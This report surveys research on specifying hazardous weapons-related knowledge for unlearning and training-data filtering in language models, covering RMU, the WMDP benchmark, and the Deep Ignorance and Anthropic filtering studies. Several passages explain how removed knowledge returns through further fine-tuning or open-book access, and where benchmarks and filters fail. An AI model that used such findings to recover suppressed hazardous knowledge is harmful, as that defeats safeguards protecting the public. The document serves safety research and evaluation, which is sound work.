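# Specifying the boundaries of hazardous knowledge for targeted removal from AI models

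## What has to be specified before knowledge can be removed from a model?

Hazardous knowledge is information that would materially help someone cause mass harm, for example with a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon. Large language models learn some of it from their training text, and researchers have been trying to remove it without damaging the models' other knowledge. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A vaccine developer and a would-be attacker may want the same page of a virology textbook. So someone must first decide which knowledge to remove and which to keep, and write that decision down as a specification.

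### How knowledge gets in, and two ways to take it out

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. During pretraining, the model predicts each next word in a huge body of text. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the words that actually came next a little more probable. The model learns facts through these adjustments, without anyone entering them individually. According to *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), a fact takes hold through many small increases in its probability, and *Facts in Stats* (2025) cites evidence that these increases fade unless later text reinforces them. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) planted invented facts in the training text of small models and found that accuracy on questions about those facts rose quickly over the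 first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Frequency is not the only factor, since the models in *LMEnt* (2025) learned some facts that appeared ten times or fewer and lost others that appeared more than a thousand times.

A model does not store the boiling point of ethanol in a row that someone could delete, as a database might. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) bases much of its case against expecting too much of unlearning on this point. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) points out that a model may also be able to work out or guess a fact it never saw stated, using text about something else.

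Developers can intervene before training or after it. Before training, they can filter chosen material out of the data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for instance, a keyword blocklist picked out suspect documents and a small classifier then reviewed them. Not every developer filters for weapons-related material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and "not safe for work" content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future training. To apply filtering to an existing model, its developer would have to retrain it from scratch.

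Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or can no longer use, the chosen knowledge. Bogen and colleagues distinguish these two goals as removal and suppression, and class most unlearning methods for generative AI as suppression. For either goal, someone must first turn the specification into a forget set, which contains text examples of what to remove, and a retain set, which contains text examples of what to preserve.

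### The unlearning objective

Most methods continue training the model so as to minimise a quantity of this form:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget is low when the model behaves on the forget set as if it lacked the knowledge. L_retain is low when the model behaves on the retain set as it did before the removal. The experimenter chooses α, which sets how much preservation counts relative to forgetting.

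Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, offer a version with both terms spelled out, alongside their test of weapons-related knowledge. Write M_old(x) for the activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes) when the original model processes a passage x, and M_new(x) for those of the model under modification. Then:

L_forget = average over the forget set of ‖M_new(x) − (M_old(x) + c·h)‖²

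L_retain = average over the retain set of ‖M_new(x) − M_old(x)‖²

Here h is a direction that represents ignorance. The researchers found it by giving the model one prompt casting it as a novice in some topic and another casting it as an expert, then subtracting the expert activations from the novice ones. The constant c sets how strongly training pushes the model in that direction. Other methods use different forget terms. Gradient ascent makes the forget text less probable, while *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to refuse.

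These expressions do not contain the specification. A few topic words enter through h, but the rest of the guidance comes from two sets of text. A rule such as "remove what helps an attacker, keep what helps a defender" affects the weights only through somebody's choice of passages, and if that person draws the line in the wrong place, training will reproduce the mistake. Li and colleagues warn that misspecifying the distribution makes the method delete too little or too much.

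The retain term offers limited protection. At the first step the old and new models are identical, so L_retain is zero and only the forget term moves the weights. The retain term counteracts damage only after it has begun, and only if it shows up on text in the retain set. Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as their retain set, and their model lost introductory virology and computer security while keeping most of its college biology. Wikitext is still used as a retain set, for example in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

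A forget set has to suit the unlearning method as well as the specification, because the choice of text can greatly affect what else the model loses. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared forget sets for removing cybersecurity knowledge, keeping the model and method fixed. A set curated by experts and one that other researchers had scraped and filtered more simply both brought the model close to the 25% it would get by guessing on a four-choice test. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 50% to 48% with the expert set, but to under 5% with the other. Under a different unlearning method, however, it was the expert set that caused the large drop in mathematics accuracy, to 4%.

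Peleg and colleagues did something similar with a harmless target, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. They first trained models on a coarse data set, with direct questions about the disaster to forget and questions about neighbouring topics to retain. Afterwards most of the models could no longer identify the first repeated letter in the word "Challenger", because that word had appeared only in the forget set. A finer data set added, among other things, retain questions that used the word in other senses. With one common method, the finer set raised accuracy on retained knowledge from 24% to 45%, compared with 51% before unlearning, and the model also forgot more of the target knowledge. They conclude that the retain set "defines the effective forget set".

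### Harm, knowledge, documents and tests

Someone who proposes to remove "weapons knowledge" may mean the harm they fear, the knowledge that would enable it, the documents that contain that knowledge, or the test questions that measure it. People can easily switch between these meanings without noticing.

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant to locksmiths and, to avoid helping burglars, decides to remove knowledge of lock-picking and keep the rest of locksmithing. The harm is burglary and the knowledge is how to open a lock without its key, and the two are fairly loosely connected. A burglar can go in through a window, and a tenant who has locked herself out needs someone who can pick locks. Bogen and colleagues make the same observation about chemistry, noting that whether an answer does harm depends on what the user already has, and that one innocuous detail may be the piece a particular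 user was missing. If a specification names only the harm ("nothing that helps burglars"), the person sorting documents has very little to sort by, while naming only the knowledge ("lock-picking") also removes the help that the tenant needed.

Specifying the knowledge by document creates a different problem, because one document can mix hazardous and harmless material. An apprentice locksmith's manual might devote one chapter in twelve to lock-picking. If the whole manual goes in the forget set, training also suppresses knowledge of key-cutting and installation, but if it is left out, the model keeps what it learned from the lock-picking chapter. Relevant knowledge also appears in documents that nobody would classify as being about lock-picking. A patent for a pick-resistant lock has to explain what it resists, and a reader who understands how pins and springs hold a cylinder shut is partway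 to understanding how to release it. Bogen and colleagues call this latent information, as opposed to observed information, which is stated in the training text. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) further trained a pretrained language model on texts that gave only the distances from an unnamed city to known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris.

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) observes that researchers usually reduce a request to forget an entity to a set of text samples about it. But forgetting Harry Potter is a different task from forgetting the Harry Potter books, as *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) notes, and the obvious documents may not be the best ones to use. Zhu and colleagues got better results from textbook-style passages that a language model wrote about the stories than from excerpts of the novels.

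The company also has to specify a test, which might be a hundred multiple-choice questions, many of them about the names of tools. A model that has lost the names will fail but may still be able to explain the job in plain words, while one that has kept them may be no help with an actual lock. Li and colleagues accept that a model could pass their own test and still be no help, since it may know the parts but lack the reasoning to combine them. However, they take a low score as a sign that the knowledge is probably missing. The Challenger experiments give some reason to doubt this. After unlearning with one widely used method, the model produced only 4% of the target facts in response to direct questions. When Peleg and colleagues added indirect questions, the figure was 80%, and when they supplied the fact and asked for the event, it was 100%.

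### Over-removal and under-removal

Removal can take out knowledge that should have stayed (over-removal) or leave in knowledge that should have gone (under-removal). Precision and recall, two measures from information retrieval, quantify these errors. Precision is the share of the lost items that the specification marked for removal, and recall is the share of the marked items that the model lost.

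Suppose the locksmiths' assistant knows 1,000 facts about locks and the specification marks 100 of them for removal. After unlearning, the assistant has lost 120 facts, 80 of them marked. Recall is 80/100, or 80%, and precision is 80/120, or about 67%. The 20 marked facts that remain are under-removal, and the 40 harmless facts that were lost are over-removal. If the company then widens the forget set and the assistant loses 300 facts, including 95 marked ones, recall rises to 95% but precision drops to about 32%, because 205 of the lost facts are harmless. Which result is better depends on whether removing 15 of the 20 remaining marked facts justifies losing 165 more harmless ones. If the specification doesn't settle this, whoever tunes α decides it.

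Precision is harder to maintain when the target is rare. If 1,000 documents in a million are hazardous, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others will discard 950 hazardous documents and 9,990 harmless ones. Its precision is under 9%.

These figures count every item equally, but pieces of knowledge about weapons are seldom equally important. The twenty facts left behind could be trivia, or they could include a step that an attacker cannot do without. The figures are also calculated as if the specification were correct, so a developer can score perfectly on both measures even if the specification marks the wrong things.

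### Privacy, copyright and hazard

Unlearning research grew out of privacy concerns. European data-protection law gives people the right to have organisations delete their personal data, and researchers asked whether a company could honour such a request without discarding the whole model. The person making the request can name the items to delete, such as an address or particular photographs. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning because the data points are specific and identifiable. A copyright holder can likewise list the works to remove.

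Even here, the list is harder to write in practice than in principle. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a deletion request covers family photographs, or pictures in which the person stands in the background, and find no obvious answer. They also describe an image generator that could draw Mickey Mouse even though its training set held no unlicensed pictures of him, because it had learned from people's own snapshots. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, add that people can list their details but cannot see which of them a model has memorised. In an experiment with invented people, they asked a model to forget some of the facts it had learned about each person. Its probability for the answers it was meant to forget fell from over 99% to 31%. For facts left off the list, it fell only to 62%, close to the 66% for facts about unrelated people, so the forgetting did not spread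 to other facts about the same person. When the request also included facts the model had never learned, the result was worse, and the figure for unrelated people fell to 41%.

Hazard removal starts from limited samples rather than a full list, and Li and colleagues want a method that generalises from those samples to a whole distribution of hazardous knowledge. The boundary of that distribution is hard to find. A model could derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course, as Bogen and colleagues note, but deleting high-school chemistry would be far too broad. Barez and colleagues rank the cases from easiest to hardest: single data points, knowledge spread over many documents, knowledge whose danger depends on context, and capabilities that arise when a model combines harmless pieces. Dual-use science falls largely among the harder cases. Barez and colleagues expect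 developers to need several rounds to specify a target, much as designers of reinforcement learning systems revise a reward after an agent finds an unforeseen way to obtain it.

Governments have long written rules for knowledge that they cannot list item by item. Secrecy classification guides, US export regulations (ITAR and EAR), and the review of dual-use biology all required officials to define a boundary in writing and other people to apply it to particular documents, so they offer a record of where such boundaries fail. These rules govern what people may disclose, whereas unlearning removes the knowledge itself. A classified report stays whole for readers with clearance, but knowledge that a developer removes from a model is gone for everyone who uses that model.

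## How did the WMDP benchmark divide weapons-related knowledge from ordinary science?

Much of the current work on removing hazardous knowledge from AI models starts from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. When Li and colleagues published it in March 2024, AI companies were testing their models for weapons knowledge in private, and each evaluation covered a few specific routes to harm. Outside researchers had no shared benchmark for testing removal methods. WMDP provided 3,668 four-choice questions (down from 4,157 in the first release), text for building forget and retain sets, and a working unlearning method.

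Academics and consultants in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry wrote the questions, starting from threat models, which are descriptions of the steps an attacker must complete. In biology, the steps run from conceiving an attack, through repeatedly designing, building and testing an agent, to releasing it. In chemistry, they run from buying materials to deploying the weapon, and in cybersecurity, from scouting a target to keeping control of it after a break-in.

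WMDP has 1,987 questions on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry, spread unevenly over these steps. About 1,240 of the cybersecurity questions concern finding weaknesses and preparing to exploit them, which Li and colleagues consider the hardest stage of many attacks, and only 20 concern scouting. They also limited the questions on some steps for safety. For example, the only questions on releasing an agent that could cause a pandemic are about historical bioweapons and bioterrorism. A step with few or no questions may therefore matter little to an attacker, or it may have been too sensitive to ask about.

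### Green, yellow and red knowledge

Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. Green is ordinary science that a model should keep, such as general biology and the basics of computer security. Red is the most hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Yellow is in between and includes expert-level virology and the reverse engineering of software. WMDP's questions test yellow knowledge as a proxy for red, because publishing questions on red knowledge would help attackers. Yellow is also the proxy for removal, since the plan is to remove red knowledge by removing yellow.

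Li and colleagues wrote the WMDP questions about components, precursors and neighbors of the hazardous knowledge itself, which they label red. The inference that removing the tested knowledge also removes the red knowledge needs a different justification for each of these three types of question.

A cyberweapon needs several parts, so a model that cannot help with one of them cannot supply the whole. This argument for targeting components holds as long as the user cannot get the missing part elsewhere. But Li and colleagues say a low-skilled person could find much of the knowledge behind their questions on building a biological agent through routine searching. Removing that knowledge from a model may do little more than make such a person search for it.

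The WMDP paper's example of a precursor is research on making existing pathogens more dangerous, which comes before the creation of new ones. The paper says that unlearning the former should remove "a large subset of the latter". A human student would probably learn the two in that order, but a language model could have memorized a passage about the later step while having only vague knowledge of the earlier one.

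The argument from neighbors is the weakest. Questions on some chemistry topics vary widely in hazard, so Li and colleagues wrote theirs close to the boundary of what they considered too sensitive. Unlearning these questions removes the more sensitive knowledge only if the effect spreads to material the method was never shown. Some spread is likely, but there is no reason for it to affect only hazardous knowledge, so if it reaches what was withheld, it will probably also remove a good deal of ordinary science.

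"The WMDP Benchmark" tries to protect ordinary science by asking mainly about offensive knowledge and leaving out topics such as biosafety protocols. This is easier in biology than in cybersecurity, where most knowledge is useful to both attackers and defenders. The paper suggests, for example, that a model could lose the history of biological weapons programs with little harm to its knowledge of medicine. For chemistry, it expresses uncertainty about whether the benefit of removal would outweigh the harm to the model's general capabilities, so it uses those questions only for measurement.

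### From levels to text

Li and colleagues then turned the levels into collections of documents. For biology, the forget set contains the papers the writers used for the questions, taken from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. The retain set samples papers from across general biology, leaving out the forget papers and any that matched keywords for the question topics. This separates the two sets cleanly, but a vaccine paper that mentions one of those topics for a harmless reason may end up in neither. The retain set is therefore weakest near the boundary, where examples of what to keep matter most.

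Li and colleagues began the cybersecurity set by searching the code-sharing site GitHub for phrases such as "red team" and "firewall bypass". A language model then rated each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive content, and they kept only passages that scored 9 or more. Their instructions to the rating model are the closest thing WMDP has to a written specification. A passage counted if it contained enough clear technical detail for a reader to carry out an offensive operation. Textbooks and resource lists that only discussed such operations did not count. For the retain set, they searched for six general computing topics, including databases and web development. None of the six is defensive security, the knowledge an offensive forget set is most likely to damage.

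The Center for AI Safety's public collection of the data, *WMDP Benchmark*, lists about 24,500 forget documents for biology but only about 1,000 for cybersecurity. A strict rating rule did not keep out low-quality documents. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes many of the cybersecurity documents as scraped GitHub pages with at most three meaningful sentences among the menus and buttons.

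### What the unlearning method removed

The first version of Li and colleagues' method pushed activations toward ignorance, but they later found that the direction made no difference and that the method worked by making the activations very large. They replaced it with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, whose forget term is

L_forget = average over the forget set of ‖M_new(x) − c·u‖²

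Here u is a direction chosen at random before training, and the other symbols are as before. RMU applies this at one fairly early layer, which leaves the later layers with little usable information. The retain term is unchanged. Since u is random, it doesn't depend on the few topic words used for the old direction, so only the two sets of text specify what to remove and what to keep.

Li and colleagues then left out their biology retain set, which was half of their specification, because RMU performed better when the retain text was quite unlike the forget text. With similar text, the retain term tended to restore the knowledge that the forget term was removing. They used Wikitext instead, and acknowledge that RMU therefore "cannot determine exactly what knowledge to unlearn and retain".

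They tested RMU on three openly available models and used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, to measure how much general knowledge the models kept. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after unlearning. Guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
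| WMDP chemistry (not a target) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

On Yi-34B, biology accuracy on WMDP fell from 75.3% to 30.7%, while the overall MMLU score fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. But the model's MMLU virology score dropped from 57.2% to 22.3%, which is no better than guessing, and its computer security score dropped from 84% to 46%. MMLU's questions on both subjects are introductory, so they cover green knowledge under Li and colleagues' own scheme. These losses barely affect the overall score because it covers 57 subjects. If all subjects counted equally, the two drops together would lower the average by only about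 1.3 points.

The damage was limited. College biology scores fell by about five points on Yi-34B, and chemistry scores fell by about three, though nobody had tried to remove chemistry knowledge. RMU seems to have targeted roughly the right area of knowledge but removed the green material there along with the yellow.

Removing harmless subjects can also damage related knowledge. Li and colleagues used RMU to remove international and professional law from Zephyr-7B but wanted to keep jurisprudence. Accuracy fell from 56.7% to 27.8% on the targeted subjects and from 71.3% to 37.0% on jurisprudence. When they removed economics, though, econometrics lost only about four points. How much accuracy a neighboring subject loses evidently depends on how the model represents the two subjects, which the person drawing the boundary can't see.

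A more carefully chosen forget set might not have helped RMU much. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, note that RMU in practice used only the first 600 of WMDP's roughly 25,000 forget articles. They found that training for longer on a random 5% of the forget set lowered WMDP scores about as much as using the full set, and that keywords from the documents accounted for much of the effect. If a few virology terms produce most of the effect, it matters little whether a particular paper belongs on the yellow side. Pal and colleagues mostly varied how much of one forget set they used, so their result is compatible with that of Zhu and colleagues, who compared different forget sets and found that they differ greatly in the damage they do elsewhere.

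RMU also probably did not erase the knowledge. When Li and colleagues trained an unlearned model further on the cybersecurity forget set, its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. They acknowledge that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, and they recommend it for models that a company keeps on its own servers, where users cannot freely retrain the weights.

### Screening and the 122 withheld questions

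Experts decided the boundary between yellow and red. Li and colleagues asked them to flag any question that seemed to contain sensitive information, and immediately dropped each flagged question. Two more experts then checked every question in biology and chemistry, where most of the concern lay. Outside lawyers reviewed the publication under the ITAR and the EAR, the US export rules for military and dual-use items.

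The procedure was cautious, since one objection was enough to exclude a question. However, the specialists judged sensitivity by "their own risk models", and Li and colleagues published no common criterion. The line between yellow and red therefore consists of decisions about individual questions. A team extending WMDP to a new field could copy the procedure but would have no published rule for judging sensitivity.

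The screening left 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish, and Li and colleagues used them to test whether removing yellow knowledge also removes red. If it does, a model unlearned on the public material should do worse on the private questions too. Zephyr-7B had similar accuracy on the public and private sets, both before and after unlearning. They conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

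The experiment rules out one way the proxy could have failed, because RMU did not leave this model's more sensitive answers intact while lowering its public scores. It supports little beyond that. It covers one small model and one field, and with only 122 questions, sampling error is eight or nine points in either direction. The private questions were also drafted alongside the public ones, so they are likely to resemble them in topic and style, and are best thought of as the part of yellow closest to red. Nobody tested whether the unlearned model was any less helpful to a person attempting something dangerous, which would be the direct test of red knowledge.

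A bigger difficulty is that RMU also reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on introductory virology to chance. If RMU simply removed everything the model knew about viruses, the private scores would have fallen just as they did, along with scores on any other virology exam. Showing that yellow knowledge has a special connection to red would require a method that lowers the private scores without lowering scores on introductory virology.

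Before unlearning, an openly available model with seven billion parameters did about as well on the questions that experts wanted to withhold as on those they were willing to publish. Perhaps the withheld facts were already common in its training text, or the questions were easy to guess.

### How much of a WMDP score is knowledge

Guessing was a problem with the public questions. *Deep Ignorance* found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Three language models that saw the answer choices without the questions scored 55%, 51% and 50%. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 expected if they had guessed independently at random.

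Guessable questions change what a low score means. The usual baseline is 25%, which assumes that a model with no relevant knowledge guesses blindly, but such a model can use cues in the wording if it reads well. *Deep Ignorance* reports that a model trained on filtered data, which gave it little opportunity to learn the material, still scored 41% on the full set. It scored 57% on the 405 guessable questions and 34% on the other 868, which the paper uses as a more robust version of the test. The paper also uses a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so that it cannot compare them.

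Yi-34B scored 30.7% after RMU, well below what anyone could get by picking the longest answer. Ignorance alone is unlikely to explain such a low score. It seems more likely that RMU impaired the model's ability to process any text on the subject, including the four answer choices. When Li and colleagues tried to force hazardous answers out of the unlearned model, it produced gibberish, which fits this reading. A score close to 25% may therefore be a sign of damage, and a method that leaves the model at 40% could have removed the knowledge with less damage.

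However, a model that answers correctly without seeing the question may still be using real knowledge. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined models' written reasoning and found that they sometimes inferred the missing question and then answered it. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a list containing styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it has inferred that the question is about recycling. Similarly, a model that knows virology may recognize the one true statement among four. Dropping all 405 guessable questions probably discards some that test real knowledge, so the shorter test is better but still imperfect.

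Another weakness is that the cybersecurity forget set seems to cover few of the answers to the cybersecurity questions. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, searched the forget sets for keywords from the correct answers. They found a match for 92.9% of biology questions but 46.1% of cybersecurity questions, and only one of the five cybersecurity matches they inspected was genuine. In one coincidental match, "address" meant a location in memory in the question and a network device's identifier in the document. They estimate that a model could have learned the answers to only 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions from the forget set. That estimate rests on the five inspected matches, and the researchers had a reason to favor a low figure, because it would help explain why their own method barely lowered the cybersecurity score. Still, the gap between the two fields is large and fits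 what is known of how Li and colleagues built the sets.

Part of the mismatch comes from what the cybersecurity questions test. Nearly 900 of them ask the model to interpret assembly code, program functions or network packets. A programmer fixing an ordinary bug uses several of these skills. Hu and colleagues argue that RMU lowers these scores by disrupting reasoning across the whole domain, whether or not the forget set covered the material. If so, the falls in WMDP's cybersecurity score and MMLU's computer security score largely result from the same disruption.

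Li and colleagues warned that multiple-choice questions miss hazards that appear only over a longer task, that a fixed set of questions cannot keep up with changing threats, and that relying on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety.

### WMDP in current use

Researchers still rely heavily on WMDP. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) and *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) both measure forgetting with WMDP and preservation with MMLU. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports lowering Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, while its MMLU score fell from 58.9% to 58.1%. Its researchers chose Zephyr-7B, now an old model, so they could take the comparison figures directly from Li and colleagues. This makes new methods easy to compare with earlier ones, but it also keeps in use the overall MMLU score, which concealed the loss of virology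 knowledge.

Outside unlearning research, WMDP is used to measure what a model knows. Inspect Evals' *WMDP* is a ready-made version in a library of tests hosted by the UK government. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) names WMDP among its benchmarks, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists it as a test of dual-use knowledge beside newer ones such as the Virology Capabilities Test. This use is less demanding and closer to Li and colleagues' suggestion that a high score could prompt a fuller evaluation by experts. A rough proxy is good enough for deciding which models need a closer look, but it is riskier for deciding what knowledge to remove from a model. The biology forget set is now also used to decide what to remove before training, as the source of the keyword list in the *Deep Ignorance* filter.

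## How do training-data filters decide what to leave out?

A developer who filters training data has to apply a specification to hundreds of millions of documents. Experts can read only a tiny fraction of them, so software makes nearly all the decisions, using word lists, small classifiers or language models that follow written instructions. One of the best-documented filters comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on unfiltered text and others on text with most of the material related to biological threats removed. The team used WMDP's biology papers as its examples of what to remove and what to keep, rather than writing its own specification, so the filter's quality is limited by how well those papers separate hazardous knowledge from the rest.

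### From papers to a list of words

The team gave 15,231 of WMDP's forget papers to Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, and asked it to extract scientific keywords that seldom appear in general text. It then asked the same model whether each keyword, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. A term stayed on the list only if at least 40% of its occurrences across WMDP's forget papers and general biology papers were in the forget papers. This left 6,178 terms. The filter either removes a document containing two or more of them from the training data immediately or sends it to a classifier for review.

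The team published a random sample of 100 terms. Many are names of viruses, but the sample also includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine", "memory b cells" and "taq dna polymerase", an enzyme that laboratories commonly use to copy DNA. The 40% rule helps explain why such terms were included. WMDP has nearly three times as many general papers as forget papers, so a term spread evenly over both would have about 27% of its occurrences in the forget papers. A term at 40% is somewhat overrepresented there, but most of its occurrences are still in the general biology papers.

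On test documents based on WMDP's papers, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. On a broader test set that added web pages, recall was again 98% but precision fell to 44%. The 44% figure is weak evidence of how the blocklist performs on the web as a whole, because the added pages were ones it had already flagged, so every harmless page among them was bound to count as a false alarm.

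Llama 3.3 labeled about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had flagged and classified roughly 8,500 of them, or 11%, as containing the targeted knowledge. If those pages are typical, nearly nine in ten of the web documents that the blocklist flags are harmless by the filter's own standard.

### How many documents change sides

The second stage is a classifier that the team trained on about 198,000 labeled documents. To help the classifier recognize the same knowledge elsewhere, the team had a language model rewrite some of WMDP's papers as lectures, exams and articles. The team also added the web pages that Llama had labeled. The classifier splits long documents into chunks and gives each chunk a probability of containing the targeted knowledge. If any chunk scores above a chosen threshold, the whole document is removed.

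*Deep Ignorance* applied the filters to a main set of 409,935,485 web documents and to a smaller set of about 89 million documents, with more scientific content, for the last stage of training. The percentages below come from the paper, and the counts are calculated from them.

| Filter | Removed from the main set | Removed from the final set |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 8.42% (34.5 million) | 9.36% (8.3 million) |
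| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | not reported | 4.96% (4.4 million) |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% (3.9 million) | 2.02% (1.8 million) |

In the main set, about 30.7 million documents count as hazardous under the first filter but acceptable under the third. The difference comes from adding a classifier and setting its threshold at 0.5. In the final set, where only the threshold changes, raising it from 0.0105 to 0.5 puts 2.6 million documents back into training. At the lower threshold, the classifier removes any document it gives at least about a 1% chance of being hazardous.

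All three filters start from the same WMDP papers, which are the closest thing they have to a specification, yet the number of documents they remove varies ninefold. The team says it preferred to remove too much and spent little effort on tuning. That is reasonable for an experiment, but a developer would need a specification that settles the trade-off between removing too much and too little.

The team inspected random samples and concluded that its filters probably have high false-positive rates, though it did not measure their accuracy on the actual training data, which would have required a great deal of labeling. Even after the classifier's review at the low threshold, the discarded documents included an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting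 compiled code from copying. These are plainly mistakes. The filters also removed a study of patients with hepatitis B and a short article on combining antibiotics, which are harder to judge, although both are ordinary medicine.

### What the filtered models lost and kept

On the 868 WMDP biology questions that are hard to guess, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the model trained on data filtered only with the blocklist scored 35%. When the models rated each answer separately, the scores were 36% and 24%, the latter being about chance. Filtering lowered the average score on four tests of general knowledge and language understanding only slightly, from 56.1% to 55.5%. It added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

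The team trained four filtered models with different combinations of the blocklist and the two-stage filter (at the low threshold). The models scored between 34% and 37% on the harder WMDP questions, and their general averages were between 55.5% and 57.9%. Some of these filters remove millions of documents that others keep, but the scores differ so little that they give a developer little help in choosing a filter. Results for a model trained with the 0.5 threshold would have been more useful, since they would show whether removing 3.9 million documents works about as well as removing 34.5 million. The team released such a model but did not include it in the tests.

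The team checked whether harmless knowledge near the target survived by reporting a separate score for high-school and college biology. That score leaves out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with WMDP's topics, so it would miss damage to introductory virology. A filter that discards documents about hepatitis and coronaviruses could easily cause such damage, as RMU did.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the finished models further on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) from WMDP's forget papers. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by methods applied after training. The ICLR 2026 conference version of *Deep Ignorance* is cautious about whether that is enough, because anyone equipped to run a hundred steps of training can run several thousand at little extra cost. The team expects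 the real obstacle to be finding good hazardous text, and notes that WMDP, a fairly harmless proxy, cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering was less effective in an open-book test, for which the team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract of a relevant paper at hand. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Filtering had stopped them from memorizing the facts but not from understanding them, so a model with a search tool may recover much of what its developer left out. A method that scrambles the model's processing of the topic blocked open-book answers, but none of the team's defenses withstood the open-book test combined with further training.

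Filtering seems to suit knowledge better than behavior. Other researchers have found that models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to push into producing it. The team suspects the two differ because a scientific fact is exact and comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no exact information to be rude. If that is right, filtering is most promising for hazards that depend on specific facts, and less so where a capable model could work out the answer from facts the filter leaves in.

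The 2025 version of *Deep Ignorance* says that real deployments need careful and precise boundaries and that attempts to draw them usually leave gray areas open to exploitation, but it adds that "we do not confront this challenge here". The researchers used the WMDP score as their target instead. Their experiments are good evidence that a developer can remove a body of text and keep a model ignorant of much of what was in it, but they provide almost no evidence about which text to remove.

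### Written rules and labeled examples

Anthropic researchers Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) came closer to using a written specification in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They set out to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One of their classifiers was a large language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a "constitution", a set of written rules about harmful content. Another was a much smaller model trained on labeled examples. They also tried methods that needed less computation, including a search for names of hazardous things.

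The researchers had no labeled documents for comparing classifiers, so they had a language model write some. Its answers to WMDP questions served as the harmful documents, and its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions served as the harmless ones. The large model with written rules did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). The small trained model scored 0.94.

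Running the large model on the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used the small one, adding the large one as a second step in one variant. The two-step filter failed, as models trained on its output did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that harm may be too nuanced to specify in a simple prompt, whereas a model trained on examples can pick up distinctions nobody wrote down. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The first seems likely in any case, because distinguishing answers to a weapons test from answers to a school exam is much easier than sorting real documents, many of which are borderline.

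With the small classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and the harmless tests showed no significant drop. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction relative to chance. With chance at 25%, the calculation is:

score above chance without filtering = 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points

score above chance with filtering = 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points

relative reduction = (8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 33%

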